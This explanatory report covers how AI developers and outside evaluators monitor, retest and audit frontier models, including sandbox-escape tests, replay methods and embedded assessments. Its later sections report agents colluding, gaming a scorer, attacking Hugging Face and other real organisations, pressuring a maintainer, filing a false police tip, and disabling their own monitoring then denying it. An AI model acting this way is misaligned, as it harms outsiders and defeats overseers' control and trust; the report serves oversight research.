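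A detector can find only the problems that someone has defined. To find others, a developer can group conversations by subject and look for groups it did not expect. In December 2024, Anthropic introduced a system called Clio that does this.

1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
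3. A model gives each group a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that come from too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. A model arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse without opening the conversations.

Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules, even though the individual conversations did not necessarily break them.

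The fourth step protects privacy by hiding small groups, but it can also hide rare failures. Suppose analysts study a million conversations and can see only groups with at least 100 users. A failure that occurs once in 20,000 conversations would turn up about 50 times, so its group would stay hidden. They could study more conversations or lower the limit, but a lower limit would make it easier to identify someone. Clio is therefore better at finding common, unexpected uses than very rare harms.

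### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Monitoring detects a failure only after users have encountered it. OpenAI's replay method can find some failures before release by having a new model rewrite the last reply in old conversations. Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed identifying information. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software, so their forecasts may not hold for those.

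The method can reveal new kinds of failure as well as estimate the frequency of known ones. The team replayed conversations with GPT-5.1 after its release and had an automated auditor look for misbehaviour. The auditor found that the model was presenting browser calculations as searches, a behaviour whose frequency the team later underestimated for GPT-5.4. OpenAI could have discovered this before GPT-5.1's launch by running the audit then. This was the only new misbehaviour of its kind that the team knew of in ChatGPT during the period, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the method would catch a rarer one.

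To find out why that forecast was so far off, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations and compared the results with what it had originally done. If OpenAI could remove the differences between the simulation and the product, the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts would be a factor of about 2.5.

Williams and colleagues also found a reason to retest models that have not changed. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the variation may be due to OpenAI's adjustments to its system prompts, and some to changes in what people asked. A rate measured in launch week may therefore be out of date a few months later.

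Agents are harder to replay, because they act on files and websites that have changed since the original session. An unreleased agent could also do damage if it had access to the real files and websites. The team therefore had a second model imitate the tools, using the original session, a copy of the code from that time and records of past tool responses. When another model tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it made that mistake only 11.6% of the time.

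OpenAI used this method on 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent. Before GPT-5.5 was released, the replay showed that it misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A developer that assumed each new model behaves at least as well as the last would have missed this.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, its estimates were within roughly a factor of three of the real failure rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of agent-related failure, such as lying about tools, than for the other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little of the work in which these failures occur.

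### The same test on every version

In a controlled test, a developer can give every version of a model the same situation. Anthropic does this with sandboxes, isolated environments that limit which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, a test that gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, when something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment.

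*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The 3.1% would be hard to interpret by itself, since the scenarios are meant to be tempting. Comparing it with Mythos 5's 39% shows that Anthropic has greatly reduced the behaviour in this test.

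The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% means very little. Anthropic would need about 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish the two rates at 95% confidence, by the usual formula for comparing two independent samples. The drop from 39% would be obvious with 100 scenarios per model.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models still reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but go on to misbehave much less often than earlier models. If the figures come from the same scenarios, the newest models use what they find outside in one in eleven to one in six of those cases. A developer that counted only successful exits would have seen a smaller improvement.

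The same test can show whether a safeguard works. Anthropic tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and checking its actions before they run. Such measures cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96%, a reduction that would take a model from 25% of cases to 1%. Customers who leave them out may face a much higher risk than Anthropic measured with them in place, which is a reason to retest when the set-up changes.

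A newer model can be worse in some respects. In Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, Opus 5 scored better than Mythos 5 on various measures, but the later Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 overall. Anthropic also found a weakness that a single overall score could have hidden. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

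A drawback of keeping a test unchanged is that models may learn to recognise it. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, so caution during the test could partly explain its good result.

### Retesting schedules

Companies largely set their own schedules for retesting, apart from the updates the Code requires. Early versions of the safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied new tests to growth in effective computing power, a measure that includes better training methods as well as extra hardware. Later versions rely more on judgement or on regular reports.

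| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024: a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements | February 2026: a risk report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | December 2023: tests whenever effective computing power more than doubles | April 2025: an assessment when a new or updated release could plausibly cross a danger threshold, or when the way people can use a model changes significantly |
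| Google DeepMind | May 2024: an aim to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training | September 2025: a new assessment when a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better |

The old numerical rules were easy for outsiders to understand, but they would have missed a new jailbreak because they measured growth in the model. OpenAI's later rule covers more of what happens after release, since a new tool or permission to retrain the model can trigger an assessment. Google DeepMind's later rule depends mostly on the model's ability. The problem with the sycophantic GPT-4o update was the model's personality, so the update would probably not have triggered a full assessment under either company's later rule.

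Of the three later rules, only Anthropic's sets a schedule. Its reports can also cover changes that no single release would reveal. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and the monitoring of internal use. It also lists changes to Anthropic's policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers need that list because redefining a threshold can move a model from one side of it to the other. METR has also begun assessing several companies' internal agents over a set period, so some of this work no longer depends on a product launch.

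Published commitments leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate", and some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. The scores measure what companies promised in 2025, and a company may test more often than its framework requires.

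### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on the company's own computers. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer can offer a safer version, but it can't make people switch or delete their copies, and it can't monitor conversations on their machines. The European Commission can order a recall, which would stop the company from distributing the model further but wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

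Once a model's weights are published, users can train it further, which can remove its refusals. Before release, the developer therefore has to test what the model could do after a capable person modifies it. OpenAI did this before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below the "High" danger level in its framework.

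The conclusion of a pre-release test depends on the methods available at the time. Two years later, people may have better tools, larger budgets and new data for training the same weights. A developer can allow for this by testing with more resources than attackers are likely to have today and by leaving a margin below the danger level, although nobody knows how large the margin should be.

Testing an open model again after release is still useful. If the model turns out to be better at finding software flaws than the first tests suggested, security teams can fix their systems sooner, and companies that host it can add filters to their services. The developer can also use the result to decide whether to publish the weights of its next model.

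## Who tests besides the developer, and with what access?

Developers run most of these tests themselves and decide which results to publish. Outside evaluators, which include government bodies, nonprofits and companies, can find problems that a developer overlooked or had little reason to look for. Most can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, so their findings depend heavily on the access the developer gives them.

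### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests advanced models for risks to national security. By May 2026, it had agreements with five developers. The UK's AISI also tests by agreement, and the two institutes sometimes work on the same model.

OpenAI and Anthropic described some of the institutes' findings in September 2025. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with an attack on the model itself and could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. At Anthropic, government testers found a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign part of its safeguards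 instead of blocking that one attack. These flaws are public because the companies chose to describe them, so the accounts are a poor guide to how many the institutes found in total.

In the autumn of 2026, AISI's access turned out to depend on the US government as well as the companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. People in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models.

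Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and offered it only to some US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that Anthropic had now twice declined to submit a model within a month.

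The dispute was short. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). US developers could again give AISI early access without going against the White House. By 1 December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, which almost certainly required OpenAI's help.

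The order of testing matters because testers have little time before a launch. OpenAI's private red-teamers had five weeks with GPT-5.6. If a US review took the first four weeks of a five-week period, AISI would have one week to find flaws, and the developer would have even less time to fix them.

### Nonprofits, companies and rivals

Private evaluators tend to specialise. METR measures how well AI agents work on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI also named Pattern Labs, which tests for hacking ability. OpenAI gave its outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking,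 and the testers used their own methods.

Developers can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025, after relaxing some of the models' safeguards. Anthropic used long conversations in simulated high-stakes situations, which it considered likely to reveal behaviour that ordinary pre-release tests would miss. VentureBeat reports that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 in these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and more often cooperated with simulated misuse.

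OpenAI's tests showed a different weakness in the Claude models, which declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. This kept their errors down but made them less useful. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released after the exercise, did better on sycophancy and misuse, although outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's findings contributed. A rival has expertise that few other evaluators can match, but also a commercial interest in the result.

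### Levels of access

Evaluators with too little access to a model may miss its dangerous capabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three kinds of access to a model before release. With black-box access, evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some of its internal values, and with white-box access, they see all of them and can train the model further.

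| Access | What evaluators can do | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public product, after release | Use the model as a customer would | Abilities hidden by safeguards; failures too rare to find within the limits on use; harm done before they start |
| Black-box | Question an unreleased model, sometimes with its reasoning visible or its refusals removed | Very rare answers; abilities that appear only after further training |
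| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Abilities that appear only after further training |
| White-box | Also examine all the internal values and train the model further | Risks that come from the company's own tools, staff and procedures |

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering a request with a particular harmful sentence. With black-box access, an evaluator needs about three million answers for a 95% chance of seeing the sentence at least once. With grey-box access, the evaluator can get the figure in one calculation by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive word, but the figure covers only that exact wording.

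White-box access helps most when a model fails a test for reasons other than lack of ability, such as refusals or little practice with the tools. An evaluator who can train the model further can remove both obstacles and test it again.

Information and time matter as well. If evaluators know that the developer tested a safeguard only in English, they can focus on other languages. They often have little time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is too short for a full METR evaluation, which takes at least one or two weeks.

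METR's test of Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026 shows how limited access can leave questions about a model's ability unanswered. METR (2026) ran the model over a remote connection on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, so the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of its ability. METR judged that the model was probably roughly on trend and could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. This outside judgment relied partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, the model's developer.

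Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access and information for evaluators. The lowest level, black-box access with minimal information, may be enough for a minor update. The middle level, grey-box access with substantial information, suits a model much more capable than the last. The highest level, white-box access with comprehensive information, is for cases such as a release decision that depends on the evaluators' results. The researchers match these levels to the EU Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain in detail what evaluators should get. If the AI Office adopted the researchers' reading, a company that offered only black-box access to a new flagship model would have trouble calling its evaluation state of the art.

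Developers have some reason to be cautious about giving outsiders access. An outsider can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and an attacker with a stolen login could use a version without safeguards. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Companies can reduce these risks by restricting evaluators' accounts and recording everything they do, or by having evaluators work on company premises.

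### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Even complete access to a model doesn't show testers how its developer uses it, including whether the company gives agents wide permissions or its staff ignore alarms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* therefore assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using agents internally. METR chose the period from 16 February to 16 March instead of waiting for a model release, and designed the exercise to be repeatable.

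Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. It wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence as a detective might:

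- means, or what harmful actions the agents were able to take;
- motive, or whether they might try;
- opportunity, or whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find and shut it down. It expected agents to become substantially better at this within months and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

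The companies could redact private information but had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. Until they approved any private information for the report, they could also leave without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether another company started the exercise and dropped out. If companies are more likely to leave when the findings are bad, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is.

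METR also acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected some of its decisions. It did not contest every redaction, and it left out some unflattering claims that it thought were not solidly defensible or very relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so the report is little help in judging which of them manages its agents best.

### Working inside the company

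Embedded assessments let evaluators see more of a company's daily practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat processors. Evaluators at an AI company can talk to the people who run a safeguard, ask for more records when an answer seems incomplete, and check what the company tells them against what they observe.

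In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in the first embedded assessment of an advanced AI developer. The pilot found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's oversight of its own agents.

The second assessment came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited the investigators back in early August, when they had questions about how it had compiled the data. They returned in mid-August for a larger set of records, because their second private report had pointed out gaps.

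By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 very long records of agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning. Three people reading for all six days would each have had to finish about 72 a day. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and describe those agents as often unreliable. According to Charnock and colleagues, they also could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure.

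In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to ongoing hosting of embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

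Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developer's control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning. METR plans to look for misbehaviour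 in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each evaluator "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs. An employee can follow up a surprising discovery in another team's work, but an evaluator with access to one training run may have to ask first. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could widen access later.

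### Choices in the design

Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that developers and evaluators must make. The OpenAI investigation falls well short of what they recommend for most of these, partly because OpenAI arranged it quickly to study a single incident.

| Choice | The OpenAI investigation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July 2026 | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what the agents can do, and the models' alignment |
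| How to gather information | Records that OpenAI supplied, experiments and answers from staff | The access that employees doing similar work have, with a reason for any refusal |
| How long to stay | Six days over three visits | Continuously |
| When to investigate | After the incident, at OpenAI's invitation | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to set | OpenAI set the dates in scope; METR took no payment but accepted free use of models | Access, security, independence and legal protection agreed in advance |
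| What to publish | One detailed report, which OpenAI could redact | A detailed report at least every three months, with a narrow right to redact |
| Whom to alert | OpenAI, through private reports | A named senior employee, then the board if a serious problem remains |

Continuous access would address a weakness of any short visit, since a company can change its tools and permissions the week after the evaluators leave. It would also save time after an incident, because the evaluators would already know the systems and have signed the legal agreements.

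Greater access also gives evaluators more chances to learn trade secrets, sometimes by accident while on site. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, separate workspaces and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised. A similar rule might make evaluators less likely to take secrets to a rival than employees who can change jobs freely.

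Legal risk is harder to remove. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company that voluntarily invites evaluators may likewise create evidence that others can use against it, a risk that a competitor avoids by keeping evaluators out.

Few people are qualified to do this work, and an organisation that sends staff to one company has fewer left to test models elsewhere. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

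### How independent are the evaluators?

Critics of the OpenAI investigation object that the company controlled too much of it. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, decided how long the investigators could stay, and could redact any private information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident or earlier incidents during training. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others.

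METR writes that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls on drafting and redactions. They nevertheless stand by their conclusions and say that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

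Even with partial access, outsiders can find things that a company doesn't know or wouldn't have concluded by itself. The three-week pilot found weaknesses that were new to Anthropic. At OpenAI, the investigators' questions led to two more visits and better data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen a private version of the Risk Report and other unpublished data, and challenging the company on this point would have been harder without them.

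Readers often have to take such conclusions on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this protected information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the types of evidence it could not discuss, so readers can see how much is missing. But they can't check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly, which matters because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

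Apollo Research has negotiated somewhat stronger terms at OpenAI, Mowshowitz reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, so OpenAI can't easily hide that it has withheld evidence.

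Money can compromise evaluators too. METR takes no payment from companies for this kind of assessment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free model access in the OpenAI investigation. METR reports that by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. This makes its income less dependent on any single company's goodwill, but it still needs companies to give it access.

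Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its plans with Accenture may make that independence hard to judge, since both companies are investing in the same evaluation capacity and Anthropic says no settled funding system exists. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work there, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. But he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence.

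Financial auditors have dealt with similar conflicts of interest for decades. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI auditors disclose their financial ties, observe waiting periods when they move to or from the industry, and use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. It also proposes four levels of assurance and places the best practice as of January 2026 at the first level, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit.

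## What failures have come to light through extended testing and review?

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models in their own tests had acted against real people or organisations. In most cases the models were trying to finish a task a tester had set, and the people affected had no part in the test. Some of the failures set off alarms at the time, but nobody looked at the records of others for months.

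### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether an agent can exploit flaws in software. In early July, OpenAI ran it with tens of thousands of agents. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and had never intended to release. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

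Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. They worked together to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. By then they could already produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

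The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI reports in its technical account that agents ran their own commands on 41 server processes in Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also misused an account at a second company and a customer's application at a third. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

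OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening.

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue.
- On 5 July, after a software service for agents had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
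- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data.
- On 19 July, another alarm went off inside OpenAI. The next day, staff connected the break-in with their own agents and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced this publicly on 21 July.

The June alarm came two weeks before the break-in began. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs. Keeping the tests off until someone understood why agents were messaging each other probably would have prevented it. Other staff had seen agents using a message board in May and June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early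 signals.

OpenAI then withdrew ExploitGym, initially blocked all outgoing network traffic from its research agents, and by 25 July had stopped all work with the research model. It also had to clean up after a further attack on its own systems on 19 July, when agents running on a different unreleased model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

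### Anthropic finds four incidents in old records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own cyber tests. Anthropic began searching through 141,006 runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three occurred in test environments from an outside company, Irregular. Claude had to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

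- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's login details to get further into its systems.
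- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

When Anthropic published these findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the break-in.

In August, while putting together records for METR, Anthropic's staff found a group of runs that the first search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other work. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

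Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, the company mostly blamed the set-up, because Claude had apparently believed its instructions and mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. By September, it thought that Claude had interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5's run from various points and added clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had seemed the best behaved of the three because it stopped without prompting, but it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

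The September account also reports that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which appears in the July account. Anthropic acknowledges that it made overly strong claims in July because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Affected organisations need to hear about incidents early, but readers should treat a company's first explanation of one as provisional.

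### Tests on the open internet

UK AISI staff found 19 out-of-scope actions in tests where they had deliberately given models internet access. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

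In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: running commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that was restricted or required a fee, and bypassing the limits of Claude's own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

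One of the websites collects tips for the Philadelphia police about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It filled in the site's form as someone who might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates to 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent the tip.

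### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI has also begun to publish accounts of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Fortune counts six such reports in September. Another Fortune article, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), counts 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

The case with the largest political effect was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June. The government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

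The series continued past 19. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation.

### Who noticed, and would a required test have helped?

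The table covers the same questions for each case. "Required" means required by the EU Code, which contains the only rules described so far that specify which harms developers must test for.

| Case | Stage | Who noticed, and how long it took | Would a required pre-release test have caught it? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal cyber tests | Hugging Face, within five days; OpenAI made the connection after nine | Probably not; OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved | OpenAI withdrew the test, shut down the research model and restricted network access |
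| Claude models attack outside organisations, from January 2026 | Cyber tests of the kind Anthropic runs before release | Anthropic, after about seven months for the oldest incident | The failure happened during such tests, but nobody spotted it | Anthropic added live monitoring, rules for outside testers and new tests |
| Mythos 5 acts against outsiders, July 2026 | A government cyber test with safeguards off | AISI, in July | Possibly, if testers had used a similar task and read the records | AISI stopped giving internet access as standard and improved isolation and monitoring |
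| Claude sends a false tip to police, July 2026 | Internal work with a model already on sale | Anthropic, which told the police after 81 days | Unlikely; the act involved no hacking or dangerous knowledge | Anthropic suspended live web access in internal evaluations and is changing its training |
| An OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal, June 2026 | Work by an OpenAI agent | OpenAI disclosed it; the government heard about three months later | Only if the test checked whether the agent respected limits on access | Australia is planning tighter rules |

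The second row is the most awkward for anyone who writes testing rules. Anthropic ran the sort of cyber test the Code expects, and the model misbehaved during it. But the test measured whether Claude could find the hidden data, so a run that attacked a real company could look like any other attempt. By the time Anthropic searched the records, customers already had Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Requiring developers to read what their agents did during a test might have helped more than requiring another test.

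Anthropic also audits its models for bad behaviour before release, but those audits did not reveal anything this severe. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has now added one to its pre-release tests, though it expects other gaps remain.

Legal deadlines for reporting incidents would not have shortened most of these delays, because under the Code the reporting period begins only when a company learns that its model was involved. That may never happen if the company never reads its records.

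### Designed tests and later reviews

Some of the failures described earlier were found by tests built to find them, such as Siren and AISI's searches for jailbreaks. The 2026 incidents were found in other ways. Anthropic found its four incidents by going through old records, and AISI found Mythos 5's actions by reading what the model had done in a test of something else. In OpenAI's case, live alarms went off and Hugging Face noticed an intruder before any systematic review.

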